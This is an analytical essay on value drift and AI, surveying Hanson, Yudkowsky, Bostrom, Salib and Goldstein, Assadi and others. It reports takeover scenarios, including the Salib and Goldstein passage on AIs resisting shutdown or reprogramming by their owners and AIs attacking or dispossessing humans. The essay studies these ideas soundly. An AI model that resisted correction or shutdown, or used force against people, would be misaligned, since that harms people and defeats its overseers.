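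Another commenter asked what Nesov meant by "our" values. He might mean the values of modern, educated Westerners, as opposed to those of the ancient Greeks, Confucius or medieval Islam, or he might mean a core that all human civilisations have shared so far, such as disapproval of stabbing someone who has just saved your life. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky usually meant the shared core, while Goertzel and Hanson meant the values that vary.

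If this is right, the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Values that vary between civilisations have changed many times without ruining the world, at least in our eyes. The commenter defines the core as what has not changed, so history contains no examples of its loss, and Goertzel and Hanson could not use the past to show that losing it would be fine. Nesov also could not count the end of Confucian family duty as a small part of the catastrophe he feared. To connect the two, someone would have to show that the process that changes the variable values will eventually erode the core as well. Hanson's assumption that human values are very plastic could provide that connection if the plasticity extends to the core.

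One commenter objected more mockingly, turning the charge of deathism on Nesov. Wouldn't it be great, the commenter asked, to be the undisputed ruler of the universe? The commenter thought this unlikely and did not even try to achieve it, and asked how defeatist that was. This is another objection that the argument proves too much. If it is a tragedy for the future to be optimised for anything other than our values, then each person can apparently say the same about a future optimised for anything other than their own values, which makes their neighbours a threat. Nesov thought a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency with no superior or rival, could keep the future good overall while letting agents with different or changing preferences live in it, if the values guiding the singleton favoured that. But those values would still have to be somebody's.

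The best objection came from a commenter who accepted that value drift is bad, "literally speaking". If the commenter lived to see the future, their values would change in response to it, and they wanted that. They wanted decisions about the future to be made by beings who had seen what it was like and had thought about what they saw. Ideally the commenter would be one of those beings, but they saw no reason to want anything different if they died first.

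This seems right about many of our values. Someone who cares about good government usually wants the voters of the year 2500 to understand their own circumstances and govern themselves well, not to follow the party platforms of 2010. A future that kept all our present opinions would then fail by our present values. Another commenter gave the example of lending at interest, which our ancestors disapproved of but might have changed their minds about if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy.

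However, the objection applies only to successors who have learned something and reflected on it. It gives us no reason to welcome values that spread because the people who held them had more children, or because firms found it profitable to copy the workers who held them. Another participant suggested reading "our values" as our values on reflection, which would let Nesov accept everything the commenter said.

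That participant then asked one of Nesov's firmest opponents, who had written that the future "is not ours to lose", whether this kind of refinement was all the opponent was defending. The opponent said no. They expected human values to shift slightly whenever someone was born or an uploaded mind was copied, and wanted them to. They thought of humanity's values as a changing collage, rather like its musical tastes or its genome. Because the opponent favoured drift itself, defining terms more carefully could not resolve the disagreement with Nesov.

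Someone else brought up puberty, which gives people a strong interest in sex before they have reflected on whether they want it. Most adults would say they are no worse off for it, so this looks like drift that turned out well. But they are judging by the values that puberty gave them. Successors whose values had drifted a long way would probably be pleased with the result too, whether or not we would be.

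### "Descendants" in place of "AI"

In 2012 Hanson based two replies to other writers on the comparison with future generations. *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that far more intelligent machines would probably exist within centuries and might compete with us or act on values unlike ours. Hanson agreed that this was likely, but thought such conflicts were common between generations. The old have always had to worry whether the young will support them and keep the old loyalties. He preferred to deal with both problems through enforceable contracts, and challenged writers on AI to say what would be different this time.

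Answering his critics in *The Singularity*, Chalmers pointed to the difference in power between humans and AI. A vastly more capable AI might want nothing that humans could offer and might have little reason to respect human law. It might respect the law anyway if its values were close enough to ours, but the history of invasions shows that even shared humanity does not guarantee this. People would therefore have to pay attention to the AI's values even if they followed Hanson's advice and relied on contracts.

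This is a good reply if the fear is that AIs will kill us or take our property, but it does not help much if the fear is that the long-run future will hold little of value. We will have no power over people born a thousand years after our deaths, however ordinary they are. If Hanson is right that their values will have drifted far from ours, the gap in power between humans and AIs is no reason to think a future shaped by AIs would be worse.

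Hanson's other reply was to "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. A later forum post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, reproduces the reply in full. Hanson begins, as he would in 2023, by linking faster growth to faster changes in values. Because lifespans have not shortened, he argues, people see more change in one lifetime than they used to, and share the world with younger and more powerful people whose values they dislike.

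Hanson then quotes a warning about AI by Muehlhauser and Salamon, openly replacing "AI" and "machines" with "descendants". In the altered passage, our descendants surpass us in science, manufacturing, charm and strategy. We cannot negotiate with them because we have nothing they need. Unless someone has specifically programmed them to preserve what we value, they may destroy it, and us, as a side effect of doing something else. Hanson thinks very little depends on whether these successors are machines or "biological meat".

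Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted AIs with transparent designs and clearly defined goals, and they wanted the world to slow work on more capable systems until researchers knew how to build such AIs. Hanson called people who want this "value totalitarians" because they would give up growth in capacity to keep control of values, much as political totalitarians give up economic growth to keep control of society. He observed that we teach our children values but are often revolted when someone brainwashes a child. He still thought value totalitarianism was an option worth considering.

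The person who reposted Hanson's comment answered that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child" or "descendant", but that the name would be no reason to treat either as we treat our children. Anyone who wants us to treat AIs like descendants has to show that AIs resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

The reply is correct about the word, but Hanson also named the features he thought mattered, greater capacity and different values. His substitution shows that a warning that mentions only those two features also applies to some future humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon would have to add something to the warning or accept that it applies to those humans.

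But the altered passage also shows how they might do this. It is not true that children, as we know them, may destroy us unless someone has specifically programmed them not to. Nobody programs children, and they very rarely destroy their parents. If a sentence is plausible about AIs but false about children, some difference between them probably explains why. Hanson could answer that the sentence will also become true of our descendants once change is fast enough, but that answer depends on his forecast of very fast growth.

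One commenter on the repost thought AI values could move further from ours than human values had moved between generations. Generations of humans have disagreed about which god to worship and which enemies they may kill, but an AI might disagree with us about whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. The commenter added that if Hanson doubted AIs would have such strange values, the dispute was about facts and no longer about philosophy.

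The reposter argued that the charge of brainwashing applies as much to building an unfriendly AI as to building a friendly one, since engineers who choose either design determine what the AI will want. The unfriendly design is probably easier to build, but that doesn't make choosing it more respectful. Hanson's worry about the concentration of power is harder to dismiss. Someone would have to stop every other team in the world from building AIs with unapproved values, and that would be alarming whether or not AIs resembled children.

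Hanson also conceded that the remedy he was criticising seemed feasible only for AI. Engineers may be able to write goals into machines, which we can't do with our great-grandchildren. Someone could therefore think the two kinds of value change are equally bad and still have a good reason to work only on AI.

### The demand for consistency

By then, each side had asked the other to be consistent. Yudkowsky wanted Hanson to say which changes in values he would refuse to accept. Hanson wanted people who feared powerful AIs with different values to say why they did not fear powerful descendants with different values. Yudkowsky had partly met this demand before Hanson made it, because his 2008 question was about "essentially arbitrary future agents" and would have applied to biological ones too.

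Nesov went further and said openly that the gradual drift of human values would lose the same future as a sudden takeover. He already believed that AIs are like our descendants, so pointing this out could not reassure him. Hanson would have had to convince him that a future shaped by those descendants would be good, which required an answer to the question Yudkowsky had asked Hanson in 2008.

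## Hanson's case that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future

In 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson what the future would be worth to us if hardly anyone in it shared our values. Hanson came closest to answering in 2023, in recorded conversations with Grace, Mowshowitz and others. He still denied that a difference in values is enough to make a future catastrophic, and he gave several reasons, some much better than others.

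Hanson writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that in four decades of talking to audiences about the future, he has found most people vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They can usually dismiss it as science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder. Hanson thinks people in the past would have voted against most of the coming changes if they had understood them, so if change has been good on the whole, that is partly because our ancestors didn't know where it was leading. He thinks the public turned down nuclear energy fifty years ago because it saw that possible future unusually clearly.

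Fear of the future may well explain why chatbots alarmed the public, but it does less to explain the views of the people Hanson was arguing with. One reader replied that he and his friends welcome most new technology but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Mowshowitz thinks turning down nuclear energy was a mistake, yet he is very afraid of AI. Even people who dislike all change will sometimes be right about a particular change, so Hanson needs reasons to think that different values would be tolerable.

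### What AIs would inherit

One reason is that AIs may not differ from us as much as people expect, at least at first. Companies want to sell AIs that can do human jobs. In Lantz's paraphrase of the conversation with Grace, Hanson argued that the best way to make such a product succeed is to make it act as though it had our values. Schools and other people similarly press children to behave as if they shared our values, and eventually the children do share them. Hanson expects AIs to take up even our quarrels, and to go on arguing about Plato and Aristotle with real feeling.

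Grace thought that a chatbot could only pretend to care, and only briefly. Hanson asked her what change in values would worry her, and she suggested AIs that just want to make a profit. When he pointed out that people want profits too, she answered that people want them as a means to other things, such as being liked. Hanson doubted that anyone knows this about themselves, since we might equally want to be liked because it is profitable. He asked whether she would be horrified to discover that a desire for status explained most of what she did. Grace replied that it matters whether anyone is having an experience they enjoy. She said that a world where a number in a ledger keeps growing and nobody feels anything would lack whatever she cares about.

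Hanson then argued that if customers care whether an AI is conscious, they will pay for one that seems conscious, and the easiest way to make it seem conscious may be to make it conscious. He guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for a conscious cook or chauffeur. Grace suspected that they might prefer one that wasn't conscious.

If she is right, the market would work against what she values. But even if Hanson is right about what customers want, they can observe only how an AI behaves, so firms will earn at least as much from a convincing imitation of feeling or loyalty if it is cheaper to make.

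In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) returned to the question of inheritance in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which argues that a mind's training reveals little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, evolution gave our ancestors a taste for energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Hanson objects that such arguments "prove way too much", because they would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training. He doubts that training reveals so little. He also doubts that all our influence has to come early, since people might keep watching how AIs behave and rewarding them accordingly for a long time.

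When Vasco Grilo reposted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, Falk Lieder supported Hanson on prediction. Lieder argued that anyone who knew that animals need quick ways to detect useful things, such as food, could have foreseen that a close imitation would set off the same detectors. Erich Grunewald answered that this may work for ice cream but that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism. We may be glad of all three, but monks leave no children, which matters when comparing AI developers with natural selection because natural selection favors traits that increase reproduction.

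Grilo added a better argument for Hanson, taken from the philosopher Maarten Boudry. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and people similarly decide which AIs to develop and release. This gives Hanson a specific mechanism for inheritance, but it works only as long as people keep making those decisions.

### Partiality and the values worth keeping

Hanson complained to Mowshowitz that people demand far more conformity from AIs than from their own grandchildren. Mowshowitz agreed that he does, and said it was good to be partial in this way.

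Hanson replied that favouring your family or region makes evolutionary sense because it tends to spread your genes or ideas, whereas favouring your own generation over later ones does not. In Quillette he imagines someone who wants to ban people from leaving Earth, because space is so much bigger that its inhabitants would eventually dominate and might kill everyone on Earth. Hanson thinks the ban would be a mistake, because space has no settlers yet and any future ones would descend from people on Earth. He regards artificial minds as another group of descendants, who would spread through the space of possible minds.

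But Mowshowitz does not value biology for its own sake, since he would also be upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to. He uses the line between humans and AIs as a rough guide to things he cares about, so Hanson would have to show that the guide is unreliable. The evolutionary argument shows at most that natural selection would not favour people with Mowshowitz's preference, which is also true of many good preferences.

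Hanson also doubts that we know what we want to keep. It could be a favourite song, music in general, or something in between, and he could find no principle for choosing among them. His explanation is that economists infer what people value from their choices, which provide much evidence about options close to those people have faced but very little about remote ones. Nobody has had to choose between a galaxy with music and one with some unknown art that is just as difficult and expressive. When Hanson imagines such choices, he finds he has no strong feelings about them.

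Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. Being unsure what you value could even be a reason for more caution. Someone who is clearing out a dead relative's house and cannot tell which papers matter will usually keep them. Grace therefore suggested delaying change until people have more control over future values. Hanson thought a delay would probably make no difference in the long run. He argued that the engineers of 1960 would not have learned much by thinking about computers for twenty years before building any more, because people learn about many things only by making them. That is true of computers, but people could replace the computers of 1960 with better ones, and they might not be able to replace AIs that had taken over.

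### The price of preventing drift

Hanson himself fears that preventing value drift would keep humanity in the solar system, where it would slowly decay. Governments would have to coordinate across the whole world indefinitely. They could not let colonists leave for other stars, because nobody could control what those colonists became. Hanson would rather let values drift so that our descendants could fill the nearest million galaxies, even though they would be very weird by our standards.

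Mowshowitz broadly agreed that global governance would be perilous, but said he would accept it to avoid an AI that destroys everything good. He and Hanson therefore disagree about what the alternative is worth. If Mowshowitz is right that AIs would leave nothing of value, a million galaxies full of them are no better than empty ones. The dangers of preventing drift can add to Hanson's other arguments that drift is tolerable, but they can't show it on their own.

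His treatment of the paperclipper shows those grounds most clearly. He told Grace that evolution would not favour one, but that is a claim about probability and leaves open what he would think if one appeared. Mowshowitz pressed him on that, asking how bad a future would have to be before he wished that nobody had built AI. Hanson said it would have to be worse than humanity living on for some number of years and then going extinct. He found such judgements very hard to make, but he admitted that a vast uniformity would disappoint him, because the universe already looks like that. He hopes for something complex and interesting, with many interacting parts.

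So Hanson does have a standard that a universe of paperclips fails, but it is very permissive. Soares's endlessly varied puppet shows, which nobody experiences, would seem to pass, though Grace would count them as worthless. Hanson said little to her about consciousness except that nobody will ever see physical proof of it.

### Law in place of shared values

Hanson proposes law as the protection against an AI that is interesting but still wants your house, and he had been recommending it since 2009. "Prefer Law To Values", his Overcoming Bias post from that year, describes asking his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like the future to contain. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop the same month, two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. He argued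 that people who have to emigrate look for a country where others will pay for their skills and sell them good things cheaply, and where nobody will rob them. They do not look for sickly inhabitants or choose a country by reading surveys of its values.

Hanson argues that while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, we should want them to be as capable as possible and law-abiding, because they will then make good trading partners. Once they far surpass us, he says, we will have few skills to offer and, like people choosing a country to retire to, will mainly need them to respect our property. He expects that our investments in such a rich economy would keep us in comfort.

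In another Overcoming Bias post, *Seek Peace, Not Values* (April 2010), Hanson replied to Chalmers, who had warned of disaster if powerful AIs had the wrong values. He listed the usual reasons for fearing foreigners. Our ancestors feared strangers because they could keep the peace only with people like themselves, but trade, contracts and treaties now work between people who are very different. Foreigners may also get richer and outbid us, or attack and rob us, but neither danger has much to do with their values. Similar values can even increase competition, since people who prefer mountains will not bid against you for a house by the sea.

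After readers objected, Hanson added that he was not denying that robots' values matter or that we have something to fear. He thought worrying about values distracts people from better precautions. He argued that humans and robots should live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and that robots should keep the peace with us through the same institutions they use to keep the peace among themselves.

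This limits his tolerance. He could accept an AI that wants only paperclips if it buys its wire, but not one that takes our land, even if it loves music and friendship as much as we do. A commenter on the 2009 post asked why engineers who can make robots value obeying the law would not give them other good values too. Hanson can answer that law does not rely on people valuing it, as long as they would lose more than they gain by breaking it. But it is hard to say what beings much stronger than us would lose.

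### Whether the law would hold

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes retirement and bequest contracts, which would let older generations save for old age and pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. If courts enforced these contracts consistently for long enough, he argues, our descendants would hesitate to break them, because doing so would make people doubt all the other contracts their society depended on. He concedes that this might not work in every scenario, but he thinks it is much safer than the strict controls needed to prove that no later generation could ever acquire values we dislike.

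The most developed recent version of the idea is Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They start from a more pessimistic premise than Hanson's, expecting capable AIs to have goals that conflict with ours by default, and they argue that present law would push humans and AIs towards war. AI companies own their systems. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it will want to switch off or reprogram the AI it has. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act first.

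Salib and Goldstein model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The table gives an example with invented payoffs and lists the humans' first.

| | AIs keep the peace | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A side that attacks gets 4 instead of 3 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each.

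Humans and AIs could not escape conflict by signing a peace treaty, because if either side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. Punishing AIs would not help much either, since an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off has little to lose. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving AIs only a right not to be shut down, because AIs could not trust humans to keep honouring it and it would make AIs better off only by making humans worse off.

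They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations already can. Humans might then offer an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would benefit both sides and be small enough for a court to enforce. Suppose the prospect of many such bargains adds 5 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace. Peace is then worth 8 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4. Keeping the peace is now a sensible choice, though it requires some trust, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. AIs would also have possessions to lose, so the threat of punishment could deter them.

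The proposal suits Hanson's first period, when the two sides have plenty to trade. But if AIs become so capable that trade with humans adds only 0.5 to their payoff, peace is worth 3.5 to them and attacking is worth 4, so attacking is again the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein think trade could stay valuable for longer than many people expect because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 programs or make 10 chairs, and a person can write one program or make one chair. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 programs for every chair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells the AI chairs for five programs each, both gain.

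But this argument doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. Hanson's own 2010 post mentions what happened to horses when cars replaced them. They could still pull carts, but most were no longer worth the cost of keeping. An AI might likewise gain a little from buying someone's chairs and a lot more from taking the land they live on.

Hanson's argument about contracts doesn't depend on human work having any value, so it fits the second period better. It does depend on AIs believing that robbing humans would endanger their contracts with one another. One discouraging precedent is that the United States broke many treaties with Native American nations in the nineteenth century, while contracts between its own citizens remained enforceable. The citizens could see that the victims were outsiders. Hanson's advice to mix humans with AIs and put them under the same institutions is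 meant to blur that distinction. It would probably help, but AIs could still easily tell who was human.

Humans could also lose everything legally. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, and asked on what basis 10 billion humans could object. They added that hyperinflation would wipe out everyone's savings. Hanson himself noted in 2009 that large numbers of immigrants might vote to overturn the laws under which you prosper. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably do not need political rights, but humans can withhold the vote only while they control the government.

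The limit is therefore weakest in the retirement period, when humans would depend on it most. Even if it held perfectly, it would address only the fear that AIs will kill or rob us, since AIs that never broke a contract could still buy almost everything and turn it into paperclips.

### What Hanson fears about human culture

By 2024 Hanson was himself warning about human cultural drift, his term for change in shared norms that natural selection no longer keeps in check. In a talk at the Manifest conference that year, he said "there's going to be hell to pay", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*.

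Hanson's post *i fear maladaptive culture*, on Overcoming Bias, explains when he thinks copying other people goes wrong. Someone who wants more fish can see who catches the most and copy how they fish. People can't so easily see which norms about marriage or status work well, so they copy the norms of whoever seems successful overall. They also punish those who deviate, so nobody can try out a different norm on a small scale. Bad norms then disappear only when whole cultures fail and others replace them. This would still be fairly safe if norms stayed the same or people changed them for good reasons, but he thinks norms now change fast and that little of the change comes from reasoning.

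*Our Big Oops*, also on Overcoming Bias, explains why Hanson thinks the danger is new. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease regularly destroyed the ones that had gone wrong. Now a single elite culture dominates the world, and cultures hardly ever die. His main evidence for the danger is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double every twenty years, would dominate within a few centuries. (At that rate a group grows about a thousandfold in two hundred years.) One reader doubted that fertility was a good example, because economic changes such as better-paid work for women may explain most of the fall, and because norms against having children tend to correct themselves, since people who ignore them leave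 more descendants.

Hanson's main fear here is maladaptation. He thinks people who hold our descendants' values will dwindle, however much we might like those values. In *Betrayed By Culture*, another Overcoming Bias post, he calls biological adaptation the most important objective criterion for rating cultures. A commenter asked why that should matter to anyone, since a man who does not want children will not think his life is going badly because his genes are not spreading. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that maladaptive lineages die out, so anyone who wants to achieve something through a long line of descendants needs that line to survive. That is true, but the descendants also have to keep wanting what that person wanted, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008.

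If adaptation is the standard, Hanson can be alarmed about human culture and relaxed about AI without contradicting himself. Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, the notes to an interview with him, presents both views. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that AI could remedy the drift of human culture. Many people who would not let capitalism control more of human life might let it control the world of AIs, where it could select among cultures strongly enough to end the drift. People could prevent this by growing so fond of AIs that they protect them from competition, or by fearing AIs so much that they insist on "aligning" them with human culture, which Hanson believes is failing.

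This remedy undermines his earlier case. He had told Grace that AIs would resemble us because human customers would reward them for it, and Boudry, in comparing AIs with dogs, had assumed that humans would decide which AIs to keep. AIs that evolved their own cultures in competition with one another would be more like feral dogs. One reader of the post objected that the obvious adaptation for such AIs would be to cut humans out altogether.

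Hanson's current view also weakens the parity claim. He thinks that human drift is dangerous because selection no longer corrects it, but that change among AIs could be healthy because selection would correct it. Since he does not share our calm about our descendants, he can hardly cite it as a reason to be calm about AIs. Nesov also doubts that human drift is harmless, but for a different reason.

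Besides maladaptation, Hanson fears losing values. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he describes his "key ask" about cultural drift as trying to save "cherished parts of our culture from being discarded by successor civs". This seems to conflict with his reply to Grace, who wanted much the same thing. When she asked whether we should try to reduce the risk that our descendants will forget what matters to us, he said that this seemed neither feasible nor fair. He may have in mind something milder than controlling the future, such as persuading successors to keep what we love. But if it is reasonable to want to save parts of our culture from being discarded by the descendants of the Amish, it seems reasonable to want to save them from being discarded by AIs.

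## The view that unchecked human evolution would itself be a catastrophe

The first reductio does not persuade some people, because they do not find it absurd that a future shaped by our descendants would be a catastrophe. Nesov accepted that conclusion outright. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) had already described how evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation until nothing we care about was left.

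### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view that evolution has a good record and will therefore keep leading somewhere good. The record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone there could consider the question. Anyone who did consider it would still live on a planet where life had survived, and would look back on a long run of success. And even if progress so far was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

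His first scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", begins with ems, which he calls uploads.

1. Some ems make many copies of themselves.
2. Researchers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standard modules spread.
4. Ems start to buy services that they used to perform for themselves. They rent arithmetic when they do their accounts, then language, and finally an executive module that runs their affairs according to their goals.
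5. Ems that prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, and over time the others outcompete them.

This process may end with enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. We value corporations only for what they do for people, because we assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its members feel. A world of interlocking modules might be like a world of corporations with no members. Bostrom worries that these modules would have no experiences and no welfare, though he doesn't object to minds that run on silicon. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each emulated mind hires help to get more of what it already values.

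The argument's weakest assumption is that minds can be split into separate modules so easily. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case packages about the size of a human mind could remain the most efficient. Bostrom acknowledges this possibility but sees no strong reason to count on it, since our minds may have their present form only because of the limits of neurons.

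In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose everything that makes their lives worth living. Humour, love, sport and conversation were compatible with evolutionary success in the past but may not be in future. The fittest workers might spend all their time on drab, repetitive tasks that improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

We do not feel this pressure now because we are badly adapted to our circumstances. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. People have fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up, so for two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population and average incomes have risen. Ems could remove both limits on population growth, since a copy is an adult from the start. If copies doubled every week,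 which is slower than Bostrom thinks possible, one em would become about 4.5 quadrillion in a year. No economy could grow that fast, so incomes would fall until most ems could barely pay for the hardware they ran on, and those that took time off might not earn enough to pay for it.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a form of advertising. Only a healthy peacock can support an extravagant tail, and poetry or dancing may similarly show off a good brain. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which ems would not need. An auditor could also inspect an em directly and certify its abilities, much as lenders today look at bank statements and ignore expensive watches. And many extravagant displays have no value in themselves. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

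Bostrom calls beings that keep consciousness and worthwhile interests *eudaemonic agents*. Competitors might drive them extinct, or leave them in peace but take everything else, so that the eudaemonic agents' share of the world kept shrinking. He considers even the peaceful outcome a disaster, because the competitors would use up resources that could have supported good lives. People who care only that humanity continues in comfort may disagree.

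These scenarios challenge the first reductio because the outsourcers descend from human beings by steps that each seem harmless. Bostrom doesn't claim that any of this will happen. He wants to replace confidence with agnosticism, but agnosticism may be enough to defeat the reductio. The woman in the earlier worked example gave a credence of 0.8 to the claim that human drift is not a catastrophe. Suppose Bostrom first lowered that to 0.5, while she still gave 0.9 to the claim that AI value change would be a catastrophe and 0.7 to parity. She would then be more confident that both of those claims are true (0.63) than that human drift is not a catastrophe, so the reductio would fail. Once she noticed that the three claims conflict, her credence that human drift is not a catastrophe would fall to about 0.27.

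Bostrom and Hanson fear for humanity's future for nearly opposite reasons. Hanson thinks natural selection no longer corrects our culture's mistakes, whereas Bostrom fears what selection will do when it works well. Hanson suggests that competition could keep the cultures of AIs healthy, but if Bostrom is right, that competition would be likely to lead to catastrophe.

### Why he thinks only a singleton could prevent it

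If unguided evolution leads to one of these futures, people could try to stop the fitter but worthless types from appearing, or change the conditions so that those types are no longer fitter.

Stopping such competitors from appearing would be very hard. Ems could eliminate copying errors by checking each copy against the original. But new types also arise when minds combine modules, acquire new abilities or simply learn, and nobody could rule out every bad result without banning experiments. The original population also already contains competitors, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

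Changing the conditions looks more promising. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and their hobbies. It could allow useful mindless machines as long as they did not take the resources that eudaemonic agents need. Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect these agents. Stronger competitors might steal resources they could not buy, and some eudaemonic agents would lose their old interests or have offspring who never shared them. People who wanted such beings to exist in a million years would also be tempted to let others pay for it.

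Bostrom argues that a single country could not keep up such a policy either. If it taxed its most productive workers to support poets, its rivals would outgrow it, and its rulers might foresee this and drop the tax early. Only a singleton would have no rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone helped to enforce. Bostrom concedes that a singleton might become a permanent, worldwide tyranny, and that what to promote now is a separate question.

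The argument assumes that any handicap is fatal if it lasts long enough. That may be true at the speed of ems, but a country whose economy grew by 2.9% a year while its rival's grew by 3% would still be more than a third of the rival's size after a thousand years. Whether it survived would depend largely on how well a smaller country could defend itself.

### Assadi's lower bound

*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future can be good or bad by this definition, which excludes bargains that leave everyone partly dissatisfied and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as an election. Assadi says defence is one of three things that could prevent an evolutionary future.

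His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an acre than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

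The farming example shows that competition can override what people want for a very long time, but it is weaker evidence that the result will be a catastrophe. Farming also led to writing, medicine and the existence of nearly everyone now alive. Few of us would undo it, though we are not neutral judges.

Competition seems weaker today, but Assadi suggests that this may not last. Most people live well above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency. Technology also changes so quickly that conditions begin to favour new institutions before selection has made the previous ones dominant. If growth and invention eventually reach physical limits, both protections will disappear. Competition might also change what people want, so that if they later got the chance to choose their future, they would choose according to the values competition had produced.

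A world government could prevent this by banning practices that give someone an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. States might achieve the same by agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving to the next spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on some remote islands could until ships reached them.

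If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.34. A 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first lowers it to about 0.27.

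Assadi gives no estimate of his own. He argues that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. Getting the bound down to 1% would require being 99% sure of one safeguard or about 78% sure of each. Being 78% sure of each is harder than it may sound, because the later probabilities are conditional on the earlier failures. For example, if states have not formed a world government because they distrust each other, that distrust is also a reason to expect them not to coordinate.

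The true probability could be higher than the bound, since a world government might exist and do nothing about competition. It could also be lower if the assumption of inevitability is too strong, since a few half-kept treaties and a modest defensive advantage might be enough together, even if neither is alone.

A 27% chance of an evolutionary future is also not a 27% chance of catastrophe, because Assadi leaves open how good such a future would be. He notes that what spreads and what is good are different properties, and that if the best futures are vastly better than the merely good ones, an imperfect match between these properties could lose most of the possible value. But if every such shortfall counts as a catastrophe, so does almost any future, including many that humans would choose.

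### Multipolar traps and decoupling

Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, named this kind of competition after an ancient god to whom people sacrificed their children. In a *multipolar trap*, anyone can get ahead by giving up something they value, so everyone eventually gives it up and nobody ends up ahead. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his off, he earns $999, while the others earn $699 and have a reason to do the same.

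A society that closed itself off and suppressed competition at home would probably lose to foreigners who had not. Alexander therefore puts his hope in a "Gardener", a power that would stand above all the competitors and optimise for human values. This is much the same remedy as the singleton.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls this too pessimistic, arguing that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish, as Alexander seems to assume. That is a fair point about people, but so little altruism may not be enough to protect the lake. Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter and costs the other 999 farmers $1 each. If he gave their losses 5% of the weight of his own, they would count for about $50, and he would still switch it off. He would need to give their losses a weight of about 30% to keep it on. The farmers would do better to watch each other,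 as the fishers of Alanya did.

All these arguments assume that competition will keep changing what the powerful want, but it might not. An agent that loves poetry can put off writing it, compete as hard as its rivals until it has secured its share of the universe, and write poetry afterwards. If every agent can do this, values *decouple* from competition, meaning that an agent's values no longer affect how well it competes, so competition no longer determines which values survive.

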